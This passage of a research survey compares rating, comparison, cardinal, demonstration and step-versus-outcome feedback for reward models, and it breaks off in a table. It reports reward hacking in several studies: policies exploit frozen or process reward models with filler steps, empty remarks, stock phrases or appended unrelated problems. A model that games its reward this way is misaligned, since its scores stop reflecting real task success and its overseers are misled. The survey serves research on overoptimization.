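A gold model's ratings and comparisons agree by construction, but human annotators' may not. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both from people. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose one of six preference grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie.

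Three to five people judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers. They discarded 10% of pairs because those three answers were too far apart and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. This filtering raised agreement between annotators (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.88, so the final dataset is much cleaner than ordinary human feedback.

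The graded preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A comparison can therefore reveal a difference too small to show on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench:

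| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Binary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 |

They concluded that the format matters little if the loss makes good use of preference strength. But the 0.3-point difference between regression and the scaled loss is too small to interpret. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so sampling error alone is around half a point, and they also used its scores to choose among checkpoints. The benefit of combining formats has somewhat better support. When the second stage used preferences derived from the ratings instead of direct preferences, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone.

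The near-tie did not hold in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which used the same two datasets with many base models and found that regression beat Bradley-Terry training by a large margin. Regression may have done better partly because it had more data, since the preference dataset leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. In *ResponseRank* (2025), giving the reward model data on whether annotators had a slight or a clear preference added 0.6 points on RewardBench, which was not statistically significant.

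Wang and colleagues also trained policies directly on both sets of preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO). On Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, the policy trained on direct preferences scored 52.8, and the one trained on preferences derived from ratings scored 47.7. Both scored below the initial policy's 55.7. Without measurements during training, we can't tell whether either policy improved before it declined.

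### When ratings and rankings disagree

An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found much less agreement between the formats. Some people rated responses from 1 to 7, and others chose between the same responses, with ties allowed. According to the paper's text, rankings derived from the ratings disagreed with the direct rankings in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables swap the two figures.

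Most disagreements between the two formats in the human feedback are mild. In 45% of comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14%.

Different people gave the ratings and the rankings, so some of the disagreement is between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's ranking with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side chose a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same scoring rule gives about 63% agreement between ratings and rankings. The two calculations may combine workers' answers differently, but the similarity suggests that ordinary label noise could explain much of the inconsistency. In Wang and colleagues' data, the same annotators gave both judgments in one sitting, which probably increased agreement between the formats.

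Annotators' explanations suggest that the feedback format can also change what people value. In one example, annotators who ranked the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained a proxy on each format, using labels from GPT-3.5, and applied best-of-64 to a 7-billion-parameter policy. When people compared responses directly, the initial policy beat a reference model 33.9% of the time, rising to 39.2% with the ratings proxy and 45.1% with the rankings proxy. But when people rated the responses instead, the ratings proxy did slightly better, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3. Which proxy looked better therefore depended on the evaluation format. A gold reward would show which proxy did better by one standard, but that standard could favor a format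 if the gold model was trained on comparisons.

### The argument for cardinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that feedback must be cardinal, meaning it must record how much better one response is than another. They prove that no algorithm using only rankings of responses can always find the policy its developer would most prefer.

The proof uses two policies. Policy 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and policy 2 gives the better answer to a question about style. One developer cares more about medicine and another more about style, but they agree on which answer to each question is better. Their binary comparisons are therefore identical, so the algorithm chooses the same policy for both developers, and one of them would have preferred the other policy.

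The Bradley-Terry model is supposed to recover strength of preference from how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum argue that almost everyone would reject both a response with a spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice, so the choice frequencies would be similar even though the stakes differ. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

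The argument is weaker for best-of-n, which needs only the right order, as Sun, Shen and Ton point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Best-of-n also chooses separately for each prompt, so it never has to accept a worse answer to one prompt to get a better answer to another. Reinforcement learning and DPO can face this trade-off because they change one set of weights that serves every prompt. Cardinal labels could therefore improve best-of-n only by making the order more accurate, but they could improve trained policies both in that way and by informing these trade-offs.

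Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal labels by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Their dataset has more than 25,000 of these judgments. They modified DPO to fit the policy's implied reward gap to the stated amount, using a squared-error loss.

They also tested the method with a gold reward model that scored pairs of existing responses. One training method received the exact score difference for each pair, and the other received only its sign. The policy trained on score differences reached about 50% higher average gold reward than the policy trained on signs. It scored higher after 2,000 steps than the other policy did after 14,000.

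This result doesn't show which labels withstand more optimization. The squared-error loss gives the policy a finite gap to match, whereas the logistic loss keeps widening the gap. After the same number of steps, the two policies may therefore be at very different distances from the starting policy. The policy trained on signs could be worse at every KL divergence, or it could have been trained past its peak gold reward. Whitfill and Slocum had also fine-tuned the gold model on their willingness-to-pay data, and its exact differences are far more precise than a person's estimates.

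The main weakness in the case for cardinal feedback is the precision of the labels. The theoretical guarantee requires accurate dollar amounts on a consistent scale, but labelers only stated what they would pay and never paid it. Only one labeler judged each training example, and on a small shared set the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economics research finds people give fairly similar answers whether payments are real or hypothetical, and that dividing by each labeler's standard deviation makes their scales comparable. This division cannot correct inconsistency within one labeler, such as valuing two similar improvements at $1 one day and $5 the next.

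Training on the real amounts gave modest gains. The policy favored the preferred response about as often as with ordinary DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when pairs with larger amounts counted for more (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This fits the argument that cardinal labels shift training toward important improvements, although the size of the benefit with human labels remains uncertain.

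### The run that would compare them

The available experiments stop short of a matched gold-reward curve in different ways.

| Study | Main outcome | Amount of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Static accuracy | None |
| Wang and colleagues | RewardBench score | None in the matched comparison |
| Bansal and colleagues | Win rate | Best-of-64, about 3.2 nats |
| Sun and colleagues | Gold reward | Best-of-500, about 5.2 nats |
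| Whitfill and Slocum | Gold reward | Training steps, with no KL axis |

Sun and colleagues measured gold reward, but they varied the training method and kept the feedback format fixed. They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison from that response alone. Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier did better with more errors. They tested only one value of n, so their results cannot show where gold reward peaks for either method.

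One gold model could supply the missing comparison as follows.

1. Sample two responses from the initial policy for each of 50,000 prompts, and score all 100,000 with the gold model.
2. Convert the same scores into binary comparisons, graded preferences with ties, and seven-point ratings. Keep the exact scores as a further condition, to show the most that finer labels could offer.
3. Train proxies of the same size with several random seeds. Use regression for ratings and exact scores, and the appropriate logistic loss for comparisons and grades. Train one more proxy on comparisons derived from the ratings, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss. Choose checkpoints using held-out labels in each proxy's own format.
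4. Optimize the same initial policy against every proxy, first with best-of-n on a shared pool of samples and then with reinforcement learning. The KL divergence of the trained policies can come from sampling, as in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold-reward experiment that used only preference labels.
5. Plot gold reward at the same KL values for every format, continuing past the peak where possible.

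The first version of the experiment should use noiseless labels and vary the number of labels, since a pair of responses requires two ratings but only one comparison. Later versions should add matched label noise. Repeating the run with a gold model trained on ratings would test whether the source of the gold reward gives one format an advantage.

The rating scale has to be chosen carefully because many responses can tie at the top grade of a short rubric. If the seven grades are equally common among the initial policy's responses to a prompt, selecting only those with the top grade takes a KL divergence of about 1.9 nats from that policy. Beyond that point, the ratings don't distinguish better responses from worse ones, and the proxy may rank them by how confidently it predicts a 7. Comparisons can still distinguish two excellent responses, but only one random pair in 49, or about 1,000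 of the 50,000 pairs, would contain two from the top grade. Both formats could therefore become unreliable at high KL.

Using both optimizers would also test the argument for cardinal feedback. If finer labels raise the gold curve under best-of-n, they must have improved the order of responses within prompts. If they help only under reinforcement learning, information about preference strength probably improves the trade-offs between prompts or makes training more stable.

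## Six formats in simulated control tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) reports the widest side-by-side test of feedback formats found so far. It trained reward models on six formats in ten environments, using simulated robots and cars instead of language models. Simulators suit this work because the reward they compute at every step can serve as the gold reward. An experimenter can also return a simulated robot to an earlier position and let an expert policy take over, which produces demonstrations and corrections on demand.

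### Synthetic judges and frozen reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of gold reward five years before Gao and colleagues. Its policies learned eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games from comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. Some labels came from people and others from a synthetic oracle, a program that picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, training on 700 of the oracle's labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

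They also had the oracle report each clip's exact total reward, and fitted a reward model to those totals by regression. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better even though they contain less information, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that regression was difficult. In the Atari games, where clipping had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

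When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies optimized against it behaved strangely. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations in nine games. The policy first learned to imitate an expert game tester. In some runs, they also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. A program paired each of the early policy's clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labeled the demonstration as preferred. The first 500 comparisons contained 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels with no extra work for the judge.

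The automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a policy exploring at random rarely scores. They hurt in Breakout, because the demonstrator never used the strong strategy of sending the ball behind the wall. In the driving game Enduro, the demonstrator averaged only 641. Policies trained on comparisons alone scored about 1,600, while those that also used demonstrations and automatic labels scored about 1,200. A reward that ranks demonstrations above everything else can therefore hold back a policy capable of outperforming the demonstrator.

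Ibarz and colleagues froze some reward models from successful runs and trained new policies against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. These are overoptimization curves with training steps instead of KL divergence on the horizontal axis. This happened even though the frozen models had learned from clips collected throughout a successful run, including skilled play. When judges kept labeling clips from the current policy, they could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared, and no exploit persisted.

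Part of the problem was that the learned rewards followed the game score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones, and in some games a policy can exploit badly timed rewards. Comparisons also gave little information about the size of the rewards. All of these reward models learned from comparisons, with or without demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether a reward learned from demonstrations alone would have been easier or harder to exploit.

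### Six labels from one reward

Metz and colleagues chose six simulated robots that walk, run, hop or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. In each environment they trained five expert policies on the true reward and kept the best four. They then collected segments of up to 50 steps from checkpoints saved during the experts' training, so the segments range from clumsy early behavior to expert performance. The same pool supplied all six formats:

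| Format | How the simulator builds the label | How the reward model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts a segment's return into one of ten bins | Squared error between the rating and the sum of predicted rewards |
| Comparison | Finds which of two segments has the higher return | Logistic loss |
| Demonstration | Lets the experts act from the segment's starting state and keeps the best attempt | Logistic loss, with the expert's attempt preferred to random behavior |
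| Correction | Uses the same expert attempt | Logistic loss, with the expert's attempt preferred to the original segment |
| Description | Averages the reward over a cluster of similar states and actions | Squared error on the cluster's average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Finds which of two clusters has the higher average reward | Logistic loss |

A segment's return is its total reward, with later steps discounted slightly. The ten rating bins have equal width, so if returns ran from 0 to 200, a segment with a return of 130 would get a 7. The comparison data excluded pairs whose returns differed by less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which removed the hardest cases.

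Demonstrations and corrections contain the same expert behavior and differ only in the behavior it is compared with. A demonstration is compared with random behavior, which is easy to outperform, so the reward model learns what competent movement looks like. A correction is compared with a segment that starts from the same state and may already be quite good, so the reward model has to learn a finer distinction. Metz and colleagues kept an expert's attempt only if it had a higher return than the original segment. They also found that, for demonstrations, random behavior worked better as the rejected example than other mediocre segments did.

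For descriptions, the least familiar of the six formats, a clustering algorithm (k-means) groups all the recorded states and actions into 10,000 clusters of similar moments, and each cluster gets one score. Since 10,000 segments of 50 steps contain 500,000 moments, a cluster covers about 50 on average. The reward model receives only the cluster's average state and action, and the robot may never have been in that average state.

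The rating loss matches the sum of predicted rewards over a segment to its rating, whatever the segment's length. In tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls, this can give good and bad segments the same target reward per step. For example, the target averages 0.2 per step both for a full 50-step segment rated 10 and for a segment rated 1 in which the robot falls after five steps. Ratings might do worse in such tasks because of this loss, rather than because a ten-point scale is a poor way to give feedback.

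Each format had five datasets of 10,000 segments or clusters, and each dataset had its own training run. The reward model was a six-layer network that scored one state and action at a time and averaged the scores from four overlapping versions of itself. Metz and colleagues trained it once and froze it, then trained a new policy against it with the algorithm and settings that had produced the experts. For most of the robots, the policy trained for one or two million steps. In Atari, policies had exploited reward models that were frozen like this.

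### Which formats produced good policies

Metz and colleagues plot the returns for each format but don't tabulate them, so the comparison is mainly about which format earned higher returns. They do give the experts' scores, which show what counts as a good return for each robot.

| Robot | Average expert return | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,186 | Combining all formats matched the best single format |
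| Walker2d | 4,353 | Combining all formats did no better than the average format |
| Swimmer | 330 | Far below training on the true reward; demonstrations did best |
| Ant | 4,030 | Far below training on the true reward, despite accurate learned rewards |
| Hopper | 3,294 | Returns held up fairly well when labels were noisy |
| Humanoid | 5,818 | Near-expert policies, despite less accurate learned rewards |

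Some formats matched the experts in three of the ten environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, with exceptions such as Swimmer. Other formats matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice, across the environments.

Descriptions probably did well in large part because each one attaches a reward to one kind of moment. A rating or comparison covers up to 50 steps, and the reward model has to infer which of them mattered. Descriptions also use exact numbers, but descriptive preferences discard those and still did well, which suggests that precision was not the main advantage.

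In earlier experiments on the robotics tasks, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results when their oracle compared single moments instead of clips. But they had only 700 labels, each about moments that happened to come up, whereas the 10,000 clusters cover the whole dataset and each score averages many rewards. The advantage may therefore come from this way of summarizing a known reward. A person could hardly score 10,000 average robot positions, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

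Demonstrations and corrections also have the advantage of coming from experts trained on the true reward for at least a million steps. Each label contains up to 50 expert actions, while a comparison only ranks behavior already in the pool. The better results from demonstrations in Swimmer could therefore come from the format or from the expert knowledge. Adding the experts' attempts to the pool of segments for ratings and comparisons would help separate these explanations.

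The experts also did not fully optimize the gold reward. In Walker2d, the four that supplied the labels scored between 3,717 and 5,860, so the weakest was far from optimal. Metz and colleagues regard the resulting mismatch between formats as the biggest limitation of their method. Ratings and descriptions are based directly on the gold reward, while demonstrations and corrections come from policies that only approximate its optimum.

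Demonstrations could lose their advantage altogether if people had to provide them. In *RLHF-Blender*, which proposes an interface for collecting several feedback formats from people, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) note that humans may be unable to demonstrate continuous control tasks. Few people could steer every joint of a simulated humanoid, though most could tell whether it was walking.

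### Noisy labels and smaller datasets

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. They built this assumption into the reward model's predicted probabilities and left the oracle's labels correct, although Metz and colleagues describe it as switching labels. Metz and colleagues did corrupt the labels in their own experiment. They used a single number, β, to set the amount of noise in every format, although the same β may not do equal damage in each.

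For comparisons, they added random errors to the returns and recomputed the winner. If returns span 200 points and β is 0.25, the errors have a standard deviation of 50. Ignoring the limits they placed on extreme errors, two segments 10 points apart would switch order about 44% of the time, and two segments 150 points apart about 2%. They also added random errors to the scores in ratings and descriptions. For demonstrations, they randomly shifted the states and actions to imitate an unskilled demonstrator.

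Noise reduced the correlation between learned and gold rewards most for ratings and comparisons. Descriptions were more stable, and policies trained on them got clearly worse only in Swimmer. The correlation for demonstrations also changed less, but it started lower. Their labels still favored expert behavior over random behavior, so noise rarely reversed which behavior the reward model was taught to prefer.

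Noise often affected the policies less than it affected the learned rewards. Moderate noise even improved some policies trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it made the reward model less likely to fit tiny differences between similar segments. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' findings from adding ties to language-model comparisons, but neither result shows whether the proxy would withstand more optimization. Metz and colleagues used three seeds per noise level, so small differences between formats are uncertain.

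Comparisons held up relatively well with fewer labels, while ratings and descriptions lost more performance. The test put descriptions at a disadvantage, though, because Metz and colleagues deleted clusters at random from the full set, which left gaps in what the descriptions covered. Someone with time to write only 1,000 descriptions would make each one broader.

### Combining the formats

If formats have different weaknesses, a combined reward might be harder to exploit than a reward learned from any single format. Metz and colleagues put the six learned rewards on a common scale and averaged them. They also tried giving a format more weight when the four versions of its reward model agreed. The combination matched the best single format in HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d it performed at or below the average of the single formats.

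Combining fewer formats may work better. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, every pair of formats that excluded corrections performed better than either format alone. Corrections were the weakest format in those trials, and including them made the combination perform worse.

An average also gives limited protection against overoptimization. If a policy finds behavior that five formats score at 0 and the sixth scores at 12, the average is 2, so the policy is still rewarded for the exploit. Coste and colleagues, whose proxies were trained on comparisons, avoided this by using the lowest score. Weighting by agreement helps only if the versions of the faulty reward model disagree about the exploit, and they may not, because they share much of their network and all of their labels.

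Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid averaging by learning one reward from all formats at once. They specify how likely each label would be under a given reward, then look for the rewards that best explain all the labels together. For a segment with return R, the probability of rating k is

P(rating = k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R),

where F is the logistic function and the cutpoints ψ mark the boundaries between ratings. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so a step from 1 to 2 can represent a different improvement from a step from 9 to 10. Comparisons and demonstrations have formulas of their own, as do stops, which record when a supervisor halts the policy. Across several control benchmarks, rewards learned jointly did better than rewards learned from one format, and the resulting policies coped better with changes to the environment.

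### Accurate rewards and poor policies

Metz and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the gold reward on a separate validation set. For the simulated robots, the correlation was high for most formats and lower for demonstrations and corrections, but it was a poor predictor of policy quality. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned rewards followed the gold reward closely, but the policies fell well short of expert level. Policies in Humanoid came close to the experts, particularly with demonstrations, even though the learned rewards were less accurate than for the other robots.

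This matters for overoptimization because correlation on a fixed dataset is the numerical counterpart of static accuracy. A hypothetical example shows how such a measure can mislead in either direction:

| Behavior | Gold reward | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Standing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Walking | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Running | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Shuffling on its back (not in the test data) | 1 | 8 | 1 |

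On the four behaviors in the test data, proxy P has a correlation of 1 with the gold reward, and proxy Q has a correlation of only 0.15. But a policy that maximizes P shuffles on its back and gets a gold reward of 1, while a policy that maximizes Q runs and gets a gold reward of 5, provided that it discovers running. Demonstrations could produce a proxy somewhat like Q, since they identify expert behavior but give little information about how to rank worse behaviors.

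Ant's policies might have failed as P's did, by exploiting errors outside the data, or they might have failed to earn much proxy reward. In some environments the policies trained on rewards that had not been rescaled, and reinforcement learning can stall if rewards are too large or too small. Plotting the proxy reward beside the gold return would distinguish these explanations, because a high proxy reward would indicate overoptimization and a low one would indicate a training problem. Metz and colleagues plot gold returns during training but not proxy rewards, so neither the peak nor the proxy-gold gap can be attributed to a format.

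Humanoid's good results don't show that its learned rewards were robust either. The labels covered behavior up to expert level, and Metz and colleagues did not expect policies to go far beyond it, because the learned rewards are unreliable there. A policy that stays near expert level has mostly stayed within the range of behavior the reward was trained on. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, labeled only the initial policy's outputs and then optimized well away from them.

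The experiment also does not plot reward against KL divergence. Measuring KL divergence in the existing runs would not be enough, because each policy starts as a randomly initialized network and most of its divergence from that starting point would reflect learning to move at all. Starting every run from the same half-trained checkpoint would make the distances more meaningful. Both rewards could then be plotted against KL divergence for every format, using the same six datasets.

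## Step labels against final-answer labels in mathematics

An outcome label records whether the final answer to a math problem is right, and process labels record whether each step of the solution is right. Mathematics suits a comparison of the two because a program can check final answers exactly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), one model supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions, and the process labels worked better under best-of-n. Results for process labels have been much less favorable under reinforcement learning, because policies quickly learn to exploit step rewards.

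### From labels to a score

Lightman and colleagues print a solution that calculates the average mark of a class in which 20 students scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The first six steps are right, but the seventh rewrites the total incorrectly, and the solution ends with 83.33 instead of 84. Its outcome label is "incorrect". Its process labels mark the first six steps as correct and the seventh as incorrect, and labeling stops there. Process labels therefore add information only when a solution is incorrect, by showing where the first mistake is.

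An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the whole solution is correct, and its prediction at the last token is the score. A process reward model learns from step labels. Lightman and colleagues multiplied its step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is right. They also tried using the minimum step probability instead, and counting steps labeled "neutral" as either right or wrong. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems, so the choice hardly mattered under best-of-n.

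*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that some process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will still reach the right answer, rather than whether each step is correct. Developers can label steps for these models by sampling many continuations from each step and checking their final answers, so all the information in these step labels comes from final answers.

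### What an exact gold reward leaves out

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a gold reward typical of recent work. A program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is mathematically equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise, so 0.5 counts as 1/2. The check takes little enough compute to run on every sample and doesn't depend on a learned model.

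The final-answer check does not test the reasoning, however. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but still passes because the question asks for |x|. Another solution takes several confused steps and then states the correct value, x = 1003, without deriving it. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the correct-answer solutions from various language models before reinforcement learning. The share fell during training, but flawed solutions persisted throughout. The answer check is therefore an exact gold reward for correct answers but a noisy one for sound solutions.

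### One oracle for both formats

In their large-scale comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained the two reward models on different data, though both started from GPT-4. The process reward model learned from about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, most of them chosen because they had a wrong answer but an earlier version of the model scored them highly. The outcome reward model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a training set roughly ten times larger that shared no solutions with the first. With best-of-1,860 sampling (about 6.5 nats), the process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and its lead over the outcome reward model grew with n. This lead could have come from the feedback format, the choice of solutions, or outcome labels that counted a solution as correct when flawed reasoning reached the right answer.

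To separate these explanations, they repeated the comparison with small models, which had used about 200 times less compute in pretraining. The large process reward model now took the place of the human labelers. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and three series of reward models trained on the same solutions with different labels:

| Labels | How the experiment produces them |
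|---|---|
| Process, from the large model | Accept or reject each step, up to the first rejected one |
| Outcome, from the large model | Accept a solution only if the large model accepts every step |
| Outcome, from answer checking | Accept a solution if its final answer is right |

The large model tended to be too lenient, so a step counted as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% probability of being wrong. Training on identical solutions removes the differences in selection and dataset size. Taking outcome labels from the large model also removes most of the lucky answers, because both formats now use the same step judgments. But the budget counts solutions, so the process series still gets several labels for each outcome label.

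Under best-of-500, process labels gave clearly higher accuracy than both kinds of outcome label at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model also beat those from answer checking. This is surprising because answer checking is the gold reward used for the final scores. Lightman and colleagues explain that the large model gives better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. A proxy trained on a stricter standard than the gold reward can therefore find more right answers than one trained on the gold reward itself.

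Uesato and coauthors had earlier found similar error rates for step labels and final-answer labels on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' findings to scale, since in the Lightman experiments a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels.

Lightman and colleagues' experiment comes close to a matched KL sweep for step labels and final-answer labels. They plotted accuracy against n, the number of solutions sampled per problem, for the best reward model in each series, and n converts directly to KL divergence. But they did not plot the proxy rewards, and best-of-500 reaches only 5.2 nats. They also chose not to train the generator against the reward models.

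### Overoptimization under best-of-n

The large outcome reward model showed slight overoptimization. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy fell slightly as n increased, while the process reward model's did not. Because the two models had different training data, the feedback format may not be the reason for this difference.

An informal experiment posted on an online forum shows a clearer decline with outcome labels. Its author sampled solutions from a language model that was weak at math and trained a classifier on about 15,000 pairs of solutions with right and wrong answers. The classifier then chose the best of n solutions to each new problem. The score of the chosen solution necessarily rises with n, but the share of right answers often rose and then fell.

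In a second version, the author made the reward slightly adversarial:

reward = (1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score

The strong score came from a classifier built on a much better math model, so the second term favored solutions to which that classifier gave low scores. Even a very small ε greatly reduced the share of correct answers before the weak score fell noticeably. When many solutions have nearly equal weak scores, a tiny preference for the worse ones can determine which solution is selected.

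The author doubted that either version was realistic. Best-of-n doesn't reproduce training dynamics, and a reward model is rarely an adversary that imitates a weaker judge. Math also isn't a close analogue of other kinds of reasoning. The experiment had no step labels, so it can't show whether step labels would have delayed the decline.

Step labels don't rule out such errors. In *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a process reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5. The search continued from that step and reached a wrong answer.

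### Combining step scores under reinforcement learning

The method of combining step scores matters far more once a policy can change how it writes. The following scores are hypothetical:

| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, four steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Wrong solution, three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
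| Same wrong solution with six trivial steps at 0.95 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| One empty remark at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Padding the wrong solution raises its mean and raises its sum above that of the correct one. Padding does not raise the minimum or the product, but both are highest for the empty remark. This problem is rare in best-of-n because the initial policy almost never writes an empty remark in place of a solution, but reinforcement learning can make such responses common.

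*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for avoiding these failures. Maximizing total step reward guarantees the best final outcome only if actions that lead to worse outcomes are always followed by less total step reward than the best actions. A reward model can score each step accurately and still violate this condition.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added the sum of step scores to a reward for the right answer. Their policy wrote more and more short steps, eventually just single words or emoji. In one solution these filler steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each but totaled 146. Accuracy ended up lower than with the answer reward alone. Two changes stabilized training. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can't increase the reward. The other rewards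 the difference between adjacent scores, so most terms cancel in the total.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum of step rewards with an approximate minimum, using a process reward model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. The opening steps of a solution, which described an approach, scored higher than attempts to carry it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. Around step 270, the answer-check reward dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising, because the policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for such a remark can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

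When *Beyond Correctness* (2025) blended the mean step score into the reward, the policy wrote verbose, repetitive steps and its responses grew uncontrollably long. Using the step scores only to choose which solutions to train on avoided this.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that the number of steps in a solution could rise or fall depending on the reward. With a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the fraction of correct steps, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, as the policy split simple additions into several calculations. When another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

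### Proxy and gold curves

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tracked both rewards while training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition. They used two public process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, and no answer reward.

When the proxy reward was Skywork's score for the last step, it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. When it was Qwen's minimum step score, it reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to reply only, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." These curves show a large proxy-gold gap, but there is no meaningful peak to find in them because the policy could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. An accuracy of 4% on the 30 problems is about one correct answer.

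To find out what Skywork had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the math. The average proxy reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The initial policy had averaged 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. Yet rewording ordinary solutions had rarely changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by more than 0.1.

A second test before training was also misleading. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of bad solutions. The search raised the average score that the small Skywork model gave these solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. It failed against Qwen, but reinforcement learning then exploited Qwen within 100 steps.

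Gadetsky and colleagues found a similar mismatch between selection and training. They trained a process reward model without any correctness labels, using a language model's probabilities to estimate where the first error was. It was competitive with models trained on human step labels at choosing the best of eight solutions. Under reinforcement learning, policies exploited this model less often and less severely than a process reward model trained on the same solutions with their true labels.

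### Whether the advantage survives training

Rahman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the matched comparison under best-of-n. They had a 32-billion-parameter verifier judge each solution 16 times and labeled each step by majority vote. They trained one reward model to give only a final verdict and another to judge every step first. They then trained a policy with each reward model, using only the final verdict as the reward.

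Average accuracy on three test sets was 33.5% with the outcome reward model and 34.0% with the process reward model. This difference is too small to interpret because two of the test sets have only 30 problems each. Accuracy was 38% with training on the answer check itself, and 41.1% with a third reward model that explained its judgment of each step.

Those runs accepted only responses in a strict format with one final answer. Without this restriction, the policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the reward models gave these responses the maximum reward. In this matched test, policies exploited the step-label formats sooner. They reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 training steps with both reward models that scored solution steps, but not until about training step 400 with the outcome reward model.

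Cheng and colleagues compared step rewards with the exact answer check instead of a learned outcome reward. These are average scores on five benchmarks, from the best checkpoint of each run:

| Initial model | Step rewards | Answer check | Step rewards, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
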